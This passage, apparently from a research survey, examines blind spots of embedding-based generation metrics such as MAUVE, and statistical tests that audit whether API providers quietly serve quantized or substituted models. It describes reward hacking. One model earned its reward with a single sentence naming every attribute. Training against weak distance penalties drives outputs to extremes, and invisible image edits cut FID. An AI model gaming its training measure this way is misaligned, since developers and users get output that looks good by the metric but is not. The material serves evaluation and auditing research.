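Pimentel and colleagues then took 2,500 human-written web articles as the reference, damaged another 2,500 in known ways, and calculated all five cluster-based divergences between the two sets. For comparison, they scored 2,500 unaltered texts from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

| Change to the human texts | Effect on the cluster-based divergences |
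|---|---|
| Removing every "a", "an" and "the" | Almost none |
| Cutting each text to a third of its length | Larger than removing articles |
| Exchanging first halves between texts | A noticeable increase |
| Removing all stopwords, such as "that" and "so" | A very large increase |
| Shuffling the words within each text | A very large increase |

Human text with every "a", "an" and "the" removed scored better than GPT-2 XL's ordinary output on all five divergences. A reader would notice the missing articles within a sentence or two. The embeddings are somewhat sensitive to grammar, since shuffling the words in each text has a large effect on the scores even though it leaves the vocabulary unchanged.

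All five divergences ranked the altered texts in the same order, so changing the formula for comparing the frequencies would not have made missing articles count for more than, say, a shorter text.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may be an advantage. The best language models already wrote grammatical text in 2022, so a metric that ignores surface features can give more weight to coherence, where the models still differed. The argument is reasonable for ranking fluent models, but it assumes that their remaining errors are not on the surface, and some of them are, such as the stock opening phrases in the poetry study described earlier. Pimentel and colleagues also warn that a developer could game a metric that ignores surface features, since text can lose its fluency without scoring much lower.

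### Random words at the start of a text

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested many more kinds of damage. They started with human-written texts, which should score well, and added an error large enough for a reader to notice. A metric failed if the damaged texts did not score worse than the originals. When they added an error in increasing amounts, the score had to fall at each step.

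The test of MAUVE used paragraphs of about 256 tokens from Wikipedia, 1,000 as the reference and 1,000 to damage. In each damaged paragraph, ten consecutive tokens were either shuffled or replaced with random ones, at the start, middle or end. The test was repeated with embeddings from three language models.

| Damage | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
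| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE hardly changes when every text begins with ten random tokens, but it drops almost to zero when the same kind of damage is at the end. Random tokens at the start lower the score from 0.961 to 0.949, which is technically enough to pass the test, but a drop of 0.012 could easily be chance, since the standard deviations across runs were 0.016 for the damaged texts and 0.007 for the originals.

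The problem comes from using the last token's state as the embedding. He and colleagues examined how GPT-2 Large processes two sample texts and found that each token draws mostly on the tokens shortly before it, so the last state mainly reflects the end of the text. RoBERTa draws heavily on particular positions throughout the text, which fits its better results, but two texts are little evidence for a general pattern.

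A different opening almost certainly changes GPT-2's last state at least slightly, according to the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues described earlier. The embedding can therefore reflect the different opening but change too little to move many texts into other clusters.

GPT-2's last state is somewhat sensitive to the first half of a text, since the divergences Pimentel and colleagues measured rose when they swapped first halves between articles. The swap changes far more than ten tokens, and often the subject as well.

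The MAUVE score computed with RoBERTa embeddings fell by more than 96% when random tokens replaced the first ten tokens of each paragraph, which are only about 4% of its length. Every damaged paragraph had the same kind of error, so the clusters could separate nearly all of them from the originals. MAUVE measures how well the clusters separate two collections, so a low score does not mean that each text is bad.

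### Sentence order and human ratings

MAUVE with RoBERTa embeddings failed to detect a different error. In this test, He and colleagues switched random pairs of sentences within each paragraph, except the last sentence, which disturbed the order of events and arguments. MAUVE also failed with GPT-2 embeddings but passed with ELECTRA embeddings, probably because ELECTRA was trained to detect tokens that another network had replaced, which makes it sensitive to errors. With ELECTRA, MAUVE's scores also fell more steeply than those of other metrics when articles or prepositions were missing, so changing the embedding can reverse the insensitivity that Pimentel and colleagues found.

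GPT-2 embeddings also responded poorly to missing text. When He and colleagues cut off the ends of the paragraphs, the score fell at the first cut and then stayed about the same, no matter how much more they removed.

Metrics are usually validated by comparing their ranking of systems with a human ranking, which would not make any of these problems obvious. He and colleagues repeated that comparison for MAUVE with eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. The rank correlation with human judgments of how human the texts seemed was 0.952 with GPT-2 embeddings, 0.929 with RoBERTa and 0.976 with ELECTRA. With only eight systems, 0.976 means that one pair of neighbors is in the wrong order, and 0.952 can result from two such pairs. MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings could rank the systems almost perfectly because none of them began every text with random tokens.

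He et al. also applied their protocol to metrics that score one text at a time. BERTScore compares the token embeddings of a summary with those of a human reference. When they cut off the ends of summaries, BERTScore's precision rose and its recall fell, so the combined score did not drop as it should have. Copying the entire source article as the summary gave a recall score of 0.332, higher than the 0.266 for human summaries.

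### Encoders that read only part of the text

Researchers still use MAUVE, often with encoders (embedding models) other than GPT-2. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reviews how they use it in differentially private text generation, which aims to produce synthetic texts that resemble private records while limiting what anyone can learn about a single record.

Many studies in this field used encoders that cut off long texts by default. Among five common encoders, the limit is 75 tokens for stsb-roberta-base-v2, 128 for paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 256 for the other three. Hu and colleagues worked with scientific abstracts averaging about 300 tokens and clinical notes averaging about 450. A 75-token limit covers about a quarter of an average abstract and a sixth of an average note.

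If two models' outputs differ only after the encoder's cutoff, no kernel can detect the difference. Encoders with short input limits therefore miss late errors, whereas MAUVE with GPT-2 mostly misses early ones because it uses GPT-2's last state.

Hu and colleagues also scored one synthetic dataset with several encoders. Weaker encoders, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, gave higher MAUVE scores than Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a much larger and more recent model. Hu and colleagues conclude that weak encoders inflate the score and hide differences in quality. This is plausible, but the weaker encoders have short default input limits as well as less ability to distinguish texts, and both may raise the score. Testing every encoder on the same number of tokens would separate the two effects. Either way, MAUVE scores from different encoders are not comparable.

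Hu and colleagues note that MAUVE is higher when the same data is divided into fewer clusters, because the clusters are coarser. In the example of legal and medical advice, giving each text its own cluster yields a divergence of 0.83 nats, and merging the four clusters into two by topic reduces it to zero. Hu and colleagues followed the usual rule of one cluster per ten texts, using 500 clusters for most methods and 200 for one that generated fewer texts. The rule makes scores from different sample sizes hard to compare.

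One evaluation computed MAUVE with encoders that specialize in scientific or medical text and read up to 512 tokens. This setup detected an obvious failure in a model trained to write abstracts with eight requested attributes, such as the field and the organism studied. The reward was the fraction of attributes present, and the model learned to write one short sentence that mentioned all eight. Its reward rose, but MAUVE fell sharply because the sentences no longer resembled abstracts.

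### Negation in current embeddings

Modern text encoders are much better than those of 2022 at tasks such as finding relevant documents, but they can still miss a contradiction between two texts that share a topic and most of their words. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to encoders learning to represent words by their contexts, since opposites tend to occur in similar contexts.

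Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested recent encoders from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families. In one example, human raters gave the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine encoders rated the headline as more similar to its negation than to the paraphrase. For example, gte-base-en-v1.5 gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. The ninth encoder gave both 0.95.

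Cao then used a large set of sentence pairs with human ratings, and added the negation of the first sentence in each pair. The results depended on how similar the original pair was:

| Human rating of the pair | How often the negation was closer than the other sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

The result in the first row is not necessarily a fault, because a sentence and its negation are at least about the same thing, while the pairs in that row have little in common. The result in the last row is more serious, because the raters considered those pairs nearly equivalent.

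### Separating meaning from wording

People usually negate a sentence by adding or changing one word, but they paraphrase it by replacing many. A test that compares negations with paraphrases therefore also compares small edits with large ones. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured this imbalance by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. Reversed instructions had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, and faithful rewrites about 0.06.

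Frias measured how well cosine similarity separates faithful rewrites from reversals, using the probability that a faithful rewrite scores higher than a reversal. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every reversal scores higher. With naturally written examples, the probability was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder setup and task, and at most 0.04 in the others.

When Frias balanced the word overlap, the results ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. In a direct comparison of complete reversals and paraphrases, both with an overlap of about 0.72, the two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. Reversing the meaning changes some current embeddings, but changing the wording usually has a larger effect. The exact values are uncertain because there were only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap.

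One deployed system compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarm. The lowest similarity among them was 0.83. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and its similarity to the original was 0.96. No other limit would have worked well, because the faithful rewrites had similar scores.

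### Numbers and facts

This system had more trouble with weakened requirements and changed quantities than with negation. On a separately written set of examples, it scored a faithful rewrite above an altered one with probability 0.44 for negations, 0.13 for weakening "must" to "should", and 0.07 for changes to quantities or units. With this encoder, a wrong dose could therefore be harder to detect than a missing "not". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) argues for testing numbers inside whole sentences because text encoders, unlike older word embeddings, can represent a number differently depending on its context.

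Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested factual changes on a larger scale. A language model produced two versions of each of 8,327 short texts. One was a near-copy with a single altered fact, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium", and the other was a rewrite in different words that kept all the facts. F2LLM-v2-80M, a small encoder from a recent family, placed the altered copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

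The rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals, so the test has an extreme form of the imbalance that Frias describes. The gap between the two similarities was 0.217 for the quarter of rewrites that were longest relative to their originals, and 0.119 for the quarter that were shortest. Even the shorter rewrites were often more than twice as long as their originals, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain at equal length. The test does show that changing one fact barely moves this encoder's embedding.

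Training the encoder on such examples helped, but the faithful rewrite was still closer in only 29% of cases. The training also made the encoder worse at other tasks. In a test of finding texts with the same content in different styles, precision fell from 99% to 88%. Accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another fell from 71% to 53%. Adeola explains that the trained encoder treats two texts as the same only if they contain exactly the same facts, so a correct but shorter statement also counts as different.

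Cao tried a method that needs less computation and leaves the encoder unchanged. It gives more weight to the entries of the embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations, which improved the results considerably. For a distribution-level evaluation, this amounts to changing the kernel while keeping the embedding. It can work because the embeddings already contain information about negation that ordinary cosine similarity gives little weight.

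### From similar pairs to similar collections

A metric can detect a difference between two collections even when each text in one is very similar to its counterpart in the other. The pair about the study drug had a similarity of 0.9608, so the squared distance between the two embeddings, scaled to length one, is 2 − 2 × 0.9608, or about 0.078. If a model reversed every instruction and all the embeddings moved by the same distance in the same direction, squared MMD with cosine similarity as the kernel would also be 0.078. With 100 texts from each collection, chance would change the estimate by at most about 0.03, and usually by much less, so a test would probably detect the difference.

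Factual errors are usually harder to detect because they tend to affect only some texts, and rarer errors need much larger samples, as shown earlier. Factual errors also differ from one another. Replacing magnesium with beryllium probably moves an embedding in a different direction from changing a date or a person's name, so the changes largely cancel in the average.

Some factual errors leave the collection of outputs unchanged. Suppose an evaluator asks for the capitals of France and Italy equally often, and the model answers "Rome" for France and "Paris" for Italy. The answers are still half "Paris" and half "Rome", so every measure that compares only the collections of answers gives a distance of zero, whatever the embedding.

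To detect the exchange, the evaluator has to embed each question together with its answer. Pillutla and colleagues do this in their MAUVE experiments, where each text is a prompt and its continuation. If the answer is one word, the question is close enough to the last token for GPT-2's state to reflect it. But if the continuation is several hundred tokens long, the prompt is at the start of the text, where He and colleagues found that GPT-2 embeddings register errors poorly. An encoder that processes only the first 75 tokens may take in the whole prompt and almost none of the answer.

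## String kernels for checking whether a served language model has changed

A string kernel compares texts token by token, without an embedding. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A string kernel therefore avoids the differences an embedding can miss when its encoder ignores everything after the first 75 tokens or mostly reflects the last few words.

One practical use is checking paid services. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models through an application programming interface (API), where customers send prompts and see only the text that comes back. A provider may save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or by answering some requests with a cheaper model. It may also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.

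Gao and colleagues treat this as a two-sample problem, which they call model equality testing. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference, such as the published weights, and tests whether both give each answer with the same probability. The kernel for two prompt-answer pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) is

K = 1{x = x′} · k(y, y′),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only answers to the same prompt count as similar, so this kernel can detect a model that exchanges the capitals of France and Italy.

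### Three string kernels

The one-hot kernel equals 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel takes every string s of consecutive tokens, multiplies the number of times s occurs in one answer by the number of times it occurs in the other, and adds up the products. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}.

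If one answer is shorter, the evaluator fills the remaining positions with a special token. The table compares "the patient is stable" with three other answers, treating each word as one token.

| Other answer | One-hot | All-substrings | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the patient is stable" | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| "the patient was stable" | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| "today the patient is stable" | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the extra word moves every other word by one position, so the Hamming kernel finds no similarity at all.

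The one-hot and all-substrings kernels are characteristic, but the Hamming kernel is not. It has one feature for each combination of a position and a token, equal to 1 if the answer has that token there. Averaging these features gives the frequency of each token at each position. If pᵢ(v) and qᵢ(v) are the frequencies of token v at position i in the reference and in the API's answers, then for a single prompt

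MMD² = Σᵢ Σᵥ (pᵢ(v) − qᵢ(v))².

The Hamming kernel therefore compares only how often each token occurs at each position, and ignores which tokens occur together.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to check a customer's identity and then decide on a loan. The reference model answers "verified, approved" half the time and "unverified, refused" the other half. The new model answers "verified, refused" half the time and "unverified, approved" the other half, so it approves loans only for people whose identity it could not confirm. Both models give "verified" as the first word in half their answers and "approved" as the second word in half.

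| Kernel | Average within the reference | Average within the new model | Average between the two | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All-substrings | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One-hot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

As in the earlier quiz example, a kernel that scores the two parts separately misses the change, while one that also compares whole answers detects it.

### Why exact matching fails on long answers

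The one-hot kernel corresponds to the embedding described earlier that gives every possible text its own coordinate, so it detects nothing unless some answers are identical. Suppose two 50-token answers from the same model have an 80% chance of agreeing on each new token, provided they have agreed so far. They are identical with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. An audit that collects ten answers from the reference and ten from the API for each of 25 prompts has 4,750 pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the API serves the same model, about 93% of such audits contain no identical pair. Identical answers are likely to be just as rare if it serves a different model.

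The Hamming kernel still works here because it counts partial matches. The table shows both kernels' power to detect three changes to Llama-3 8B, with an average of ten answers per prompt. The model continued short extracts from Wikipedia articles in five languages for one task and completed pieces of code for the other.

| Change | Hamming, Wikipedia | One-hot, Wikipedia | Hamming, code | One-hot, code |
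|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

On Wikipedia text, the one-hot test rejects no more than 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. It does better on code, probably because programs have fewer natural completions, so identical answers are more common.

The one-hot kernel is a good choice when there are only a few possible answers, because matches are then frequent. This was the case in the refusal example, which used the same kernel. *AgentProv* (2026) also uses it, to check which tool a model selects from a fixed set.

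### Power against known changes

Gao and colleagues measured the Hamming test's power with 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of ten answers to each, up to 50 tokens long. The reference was the model with full-precision (32-bit) weights. The Hamming test's median power was 77.4%, higher than that of the characteristic kernels or of two classical tests that count identical answers.

The median covers very different results. Here is the power for five of the eight models:

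| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

This test nearly always detects an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 70B, but a customer learns almost nothing from using it to audit an 8-bit version of Gemma-2.

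The test also had low power against 16-bit (fp16) weights. Its power rose only slowly as the number of answers per prompt increased to 100, while other two-sample tests reached full power. Gao and colleagues infer that the Hamming kernel hardly captures the differences between the two precisions.

Substituting a different model is easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test had 100% power to distinguish every pair tested except some pairs of Llama models, for which power fell as low as 53%. It also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

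Those comparisons between models used characters instead of tokens, because models divide text into tokens differently and many APIs return only text. Comparing characters reduces the test's power. For Llama-3 8B, the power to detect 4-bit weights fell from 93% to 38%. Gao and colleagues attribute such losses to the larger number of possible strings. Replacing a word with a longer one also shifts every later character, which may contribute. With 50 answers per prompt instead of ten, power rose to nearly 100%.

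### An audit of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the Hamming test to 31 endpoints sold by nine companies. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models. An honest provider might use either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so they compared each endpoint with both versions and counted it as different only if both tests rejected at the 1% significance level. They repeated this on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half the repetitions rejected. They used a stricter significance level when they tested several sets of prompts.

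The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. These were all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. No audit cost more than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication.)

Some differences were large. The squared MMD between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the published weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Perplexity's answers seem less varied than the reference model's. All three of its continuations of an extract about a book of interviews gave the publisher and year as "St. Martin's Press, 1988", while the reference model gave different details each time.

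An endpoint that the test flags may be no worse than the reference. Gao and colleagues found that squared MMD explained about 39% of the variation in absolute accuracy differences on programming problems (R² = 0.392). The distance also doesn't show which version is better. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B solved 68% of the problems, against 67% for the full-precision reference, yet the test rejected it every time on those prompts. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B and a 4-bit version both solved almost none of the problems, but the distance between them was large because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

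Versions of a model that pass the audit can still differ in quality. Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of the problems with 32-bit weights but 39% with 16-bit weights, and both versions passed.

### Partial substitution and honest differences

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the Hamming kernel against providers who try to avoid detection. When the provider replaced a smaller model with an 8-bit version, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the false alarm rate of 5%. This is closer to the 8% that Gao and colleagues found for Llama-3.1 8B than to the 79% they found for Llama-3 8B.

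For the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the test could detect a full switch to 8-bit weights. But when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the 8-bit version, its power fell to about 5%. Because MMD is proportional to the share of changed answers, sending 20% of requests to the 8-bit version produces 1/25 of the squared MMD of a full switch, and sending 10% produces 1/100.

An honest provider's outputs can also differ from those of a reference copy of the model. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B through several APIs and on their own computers, using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. In theory, each model's answers should have been identical everywhere. Across 100 prompts, the APIs' answers never exactly matched the local ones, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A sufficiently sensitive equality test will reject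 an honest provider because of such differences. *CertClaim* (2026) similarly objects that these tests compare a service with one configuration of the claimed model, so a legitimate change in deployment looks like substitution.

Log probabilities measure how likely each token was under the model. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. But the provider decides whether to return them, and in March 2025 Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, Mistral and Nebius did not.

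### Ranking answers under the reference model

An auditor with the published weights can calculate probabilities without relying on the API. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the weights to measure how typical each API answer is for the reference model.

For every prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the API and generates 100 locally. At each position in an answer, the reference model ranks every possible next token from most to least probable. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains, so an answer made only of top choices scores zero. The auditor then calculates

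r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties)/100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the API serves the reference model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts, the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of whether values follow a given distribution, shows whether this is so.

Each token's rank depends on the words before it, so this test can detect the change in the loan example. After "verified", the reference model ranks "approved" first and "refused" no higher than second, so every answer from the new model gets an r of at least 0.5. The test also misses some differences, because it reduces each answer to one number and cannot distinguish answers with the same score.

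Zhu and colleagues gave both tests 100 API answers and varied the share of requests that went to a quantized model. The table shows power averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%.

| Quantized model | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
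| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test was better at detecting 4-bit weights, but neither test reliably detected 8-bit weights. The Hamming test also used fewer answers than in the original experiments (100 from ten prompts instead of 250 from 25).

The rank test is also harder for a provider to recognize as an audit, because it can use ordinary questions, each sent once, whereas the Hamming test has to repeat every prompt.

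Because the Hamming kernel depends on position, it caused a false alarm when Zhu and colleagues audited a Mistral model served by Hugging Face. The Hamming test rejected in every trial, while the rank test rejected in only 19%. The API had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

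### Counting untypical answers

Partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged, so averaging over all of them dilutes the evidence. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts only the answers that look very unusual for the claimed model. The test also needs one API answer per prompt and the model's weights.

Under the claimed model, each token has a surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. The model also gives the expected surprisal Hₜ at position t and its variance σₜ². If the actual surprisal is sₜ, the score of an answer is

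z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²).

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at each of 30 positions, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A typical answer contains three of the less likely tokens and has a score of zero. An answer with eight of them has a score of about 3.04, so the test counts it because its score is above 3.

Honest providers may set different temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. A higher temperature makes all answers look more surprising. Mei and colleagues therefore find the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero before counting the unusual answers. To set the limit on that count, they run the claimed model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and base the limit on the one with the highest count. The limits were between 5 and 8 out of 200. On 26 ordinary endpoints that they treated as honest, the false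 alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

The table shows the test's power with 200 requests when the provider answers 10% of them with another model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
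| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |

About 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, so roughly 30% to 45% of those 20 have to look very unusual. A model from another family easily produces that many unusual answers, but the previous release of the same model may not. In the second row, the test still detected almost nothing in long answers when the substitute handled 25% of requests.

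With the same set of legitimate configurations, the Hamming and rank tests both had zero power to detect 10% substitution by the closest substitutes on short answers. Their power is below the usual 5% because the limit has to cover the most unusual honest configuration, and that limit is high without the temperature adjustment. These tests therefore perform poorly when honest providers vary widely, but the comparison doesn't show that they are useless against a single known reference.

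The tail test also ignores changes that the Hamming test was meant to find. It counts some quantized weights as legitimate, and endpoints with 4-bit weights passed it when answers were short. A provider whose answers have lost variety might also pass, because the test can treat the loss as a lower temperature. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) shows that the same choice arises in rank tests of conversations. Using a classifier's output as the score checks which model is answering, while using likelihoods checks the exact configuration.

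A full audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The auditor has to calculate probabilities for the entire vocabulary. When Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most probable tokens, power in the long-answer test of Qwen fell from 69% to 8%.

### Testing closed models with short questions

Nobody outside the company can run a closed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use the rank test or the tail test. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for model services, notes that a customer of such a model can use equality testing only to compare the API's current answers with its past ones. But when a reseller offers the model, customers can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's API.

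In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare a reseller's model with the developer's using five questions that have few possible answers, such as choosing a number at random from a list. Models differ in how often they give each answer. The auditor asks the reseller's model each question 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored ones from the developer's. Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the observed count of each answer with the count expected if the models were the same, gives a p-value for each question.

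Miao and colleagues combine the p-values by averaging tan[π(1/2 − p)], which becomes very large when p is close to zero. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005. One question with a very small p-value is therefore enough to detect a change, even if the others show no difference.

Because there are few possible answers, the test can compare their whole distribution without losing any differences, as the one-hot kernel does for tool choices. It does not check longer answers, though, and a reseller who recognizes the questions can send them to the genuine model. The auditor needs only text from both services, and Miao and colleagues estimated that the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for four models. When a reseller claimed to serve one of those four and answered every request with either that model or one of 15 others,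 the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

Those results are for full substitution. Detection is much harder when the substitute handles only 10% of requests. Suppose the claimed model chooses "7" in 20% of answers and the substitute does so in 60%. If the substitute handles every request, the expected number of sevens in 50 answers rises from 10 to 30. If it handles 10% of them, the expected number rises only to 12, and the actual count typically varies by about 3 by chance. For partial substitution, Miao and colleagues instead use simulations to test how well they can estimate the substitute's share of requests. With 50 answers per question and a true share of 50%, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points.

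Harmless changes can also trigger this test. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its instructions or settings. The test often rejected GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models even with minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. With moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase answers, it rejected the DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time.

Testing knowledge is another option that requires only text. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) measures accuracy on a bank of questions. In simulations where a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test flagged about 94% of cases when the claimed model was Anthropic's Opus and about half when it was OpenAI's Astra. But when Luna, another OpenAI model, substituted for Astra, the test flagged no cases at 10% of requests and 4% at 25%. Unlike the Hamming kernel, this test depends on whether answers are correct, so it can't distinguish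 two models that know about the same amount.

If the provider cooperates, the auditor doesn't have to infer the model from its answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, so the provider doesn't know in advance which ones it will be asked about. Afterward, the auditor asks the provider to prove how closely its calculations for those requests match the committed model. The system reduces the provider's capacity by about 1%.

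## Training an image generator against a fixed measure

Most of the models described so far were not trained to score well on the measure used to evaluate them. Errors that a measure can't detect matter much more when a developer trains a model to lower the measured distance, because training can lower it through changes that introduce those errors.

Training a model Q to match a reference P under a measure D pushes Q toward distributions for which D(P, Q) = 0. If D cannot detect some differences from P, many distributions meet this condition, and each is as good a solution under D as P itself. Other factors then determine which one the model reaches. It may settle on the one nearest its starting point, or on one that scores higher on a second reward.

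### A moderate reference and a reward for extreme answers

Suppose a model answers questions about a proposed law. The feature x is −1 if an answer strongly opposes the law, 0 if it is moderate and +1 if it strongly supports the law. The reference always gives a moderate answer. Users like forceful answers, so training gives one point for −1 or +1 and nothing for 0. To keep the model close to the reference, the developer subtracts β times the squared difference between the two mean features. If the model opposes the law in a fraction a of its answers and supports it in a fraction b, training maximizes

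a + b − β(b − a)².

The best solution is a = b = 1/2. The model then receives the full reward and no penalty, although it never gives a moderate answer. Raising β does not help, because a larger penalty only balances the two extremes more closely.

Other penalties give different results:

| Penalty, multiplied by β | Best share of extreme answers | Share at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between means | 100% for every β | 100% |
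| Squared Fréchet distance | 100% if β < 1, 0% if β > 1 | 0% |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 1.41/β, up to 100% | 14% |

Although the Gaussian kernel is characteristic, penalizing squared MMD always leaves some extreme answers. If a share p of the answers is extreme, split evenly, the reward is p but the squared MMD is 0.355p², so the first few extreme answers add almost nothing to the penalty. Penalizing MMD instead of its square would remove the extreme answers once β exceeded about 1.7.

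The Fréchet distance works here only because the reference does not vary. For references that do vary, *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general recipe for a distribution at distance zero. The recipe places two points along each main direction of the reference embeddings, one on each side of the mean at distance √v, where v is the sum of the variances along these directions. Each point along a direction with variance λ has probability λ/(2v). With two directions of variance 3 and 1, v is 4, so the points lie 2 away from the mean, with probability 3/8 each along the first direction and 1/8 each along the second. The variances are then 2 × (3/8) × 4 = 3 and 2 × (1/8) × 4 = 1. Inception has 2,048 features, so at most 4,096 points are needed to reach distance zero from a whole collection of photographs.

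The recipe specifies embeddings, and there may be no images with those embeddings. Berthet and colleagues tried to approximate them by altering 4,096 copies of one image, moving each copy's embedding toward one of those embeddings. The alterations are invisible unless magnified, so a viewer would still see the same picture every time. FID nevertheless fell to 11.2% of its starting value, and a Gaussian MMD on the same features fell to 12.2%.

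Berthet and colleagues' own measure, MIND, held up better but still fell to 31.1% of its original value. It uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of embeddings onto many random directions, sorts the values along each one and averages the squared gaps between values of equal rank. MIND fell less because this distance is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical. The drop is partly due to Inception, because invisible changes to an image can move its embedding a long way.

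### Ignored errors and errors that improve the score

Optimization can lead to two kinds of failure, and one is an error the measure ignores. In the example of the proposed law, the penalty on means doesn't register the split into extremes. Such an error needs another cause, which here is the reward for forceful answers. Without that reward, nothing would push the model toward or away from the extremes.

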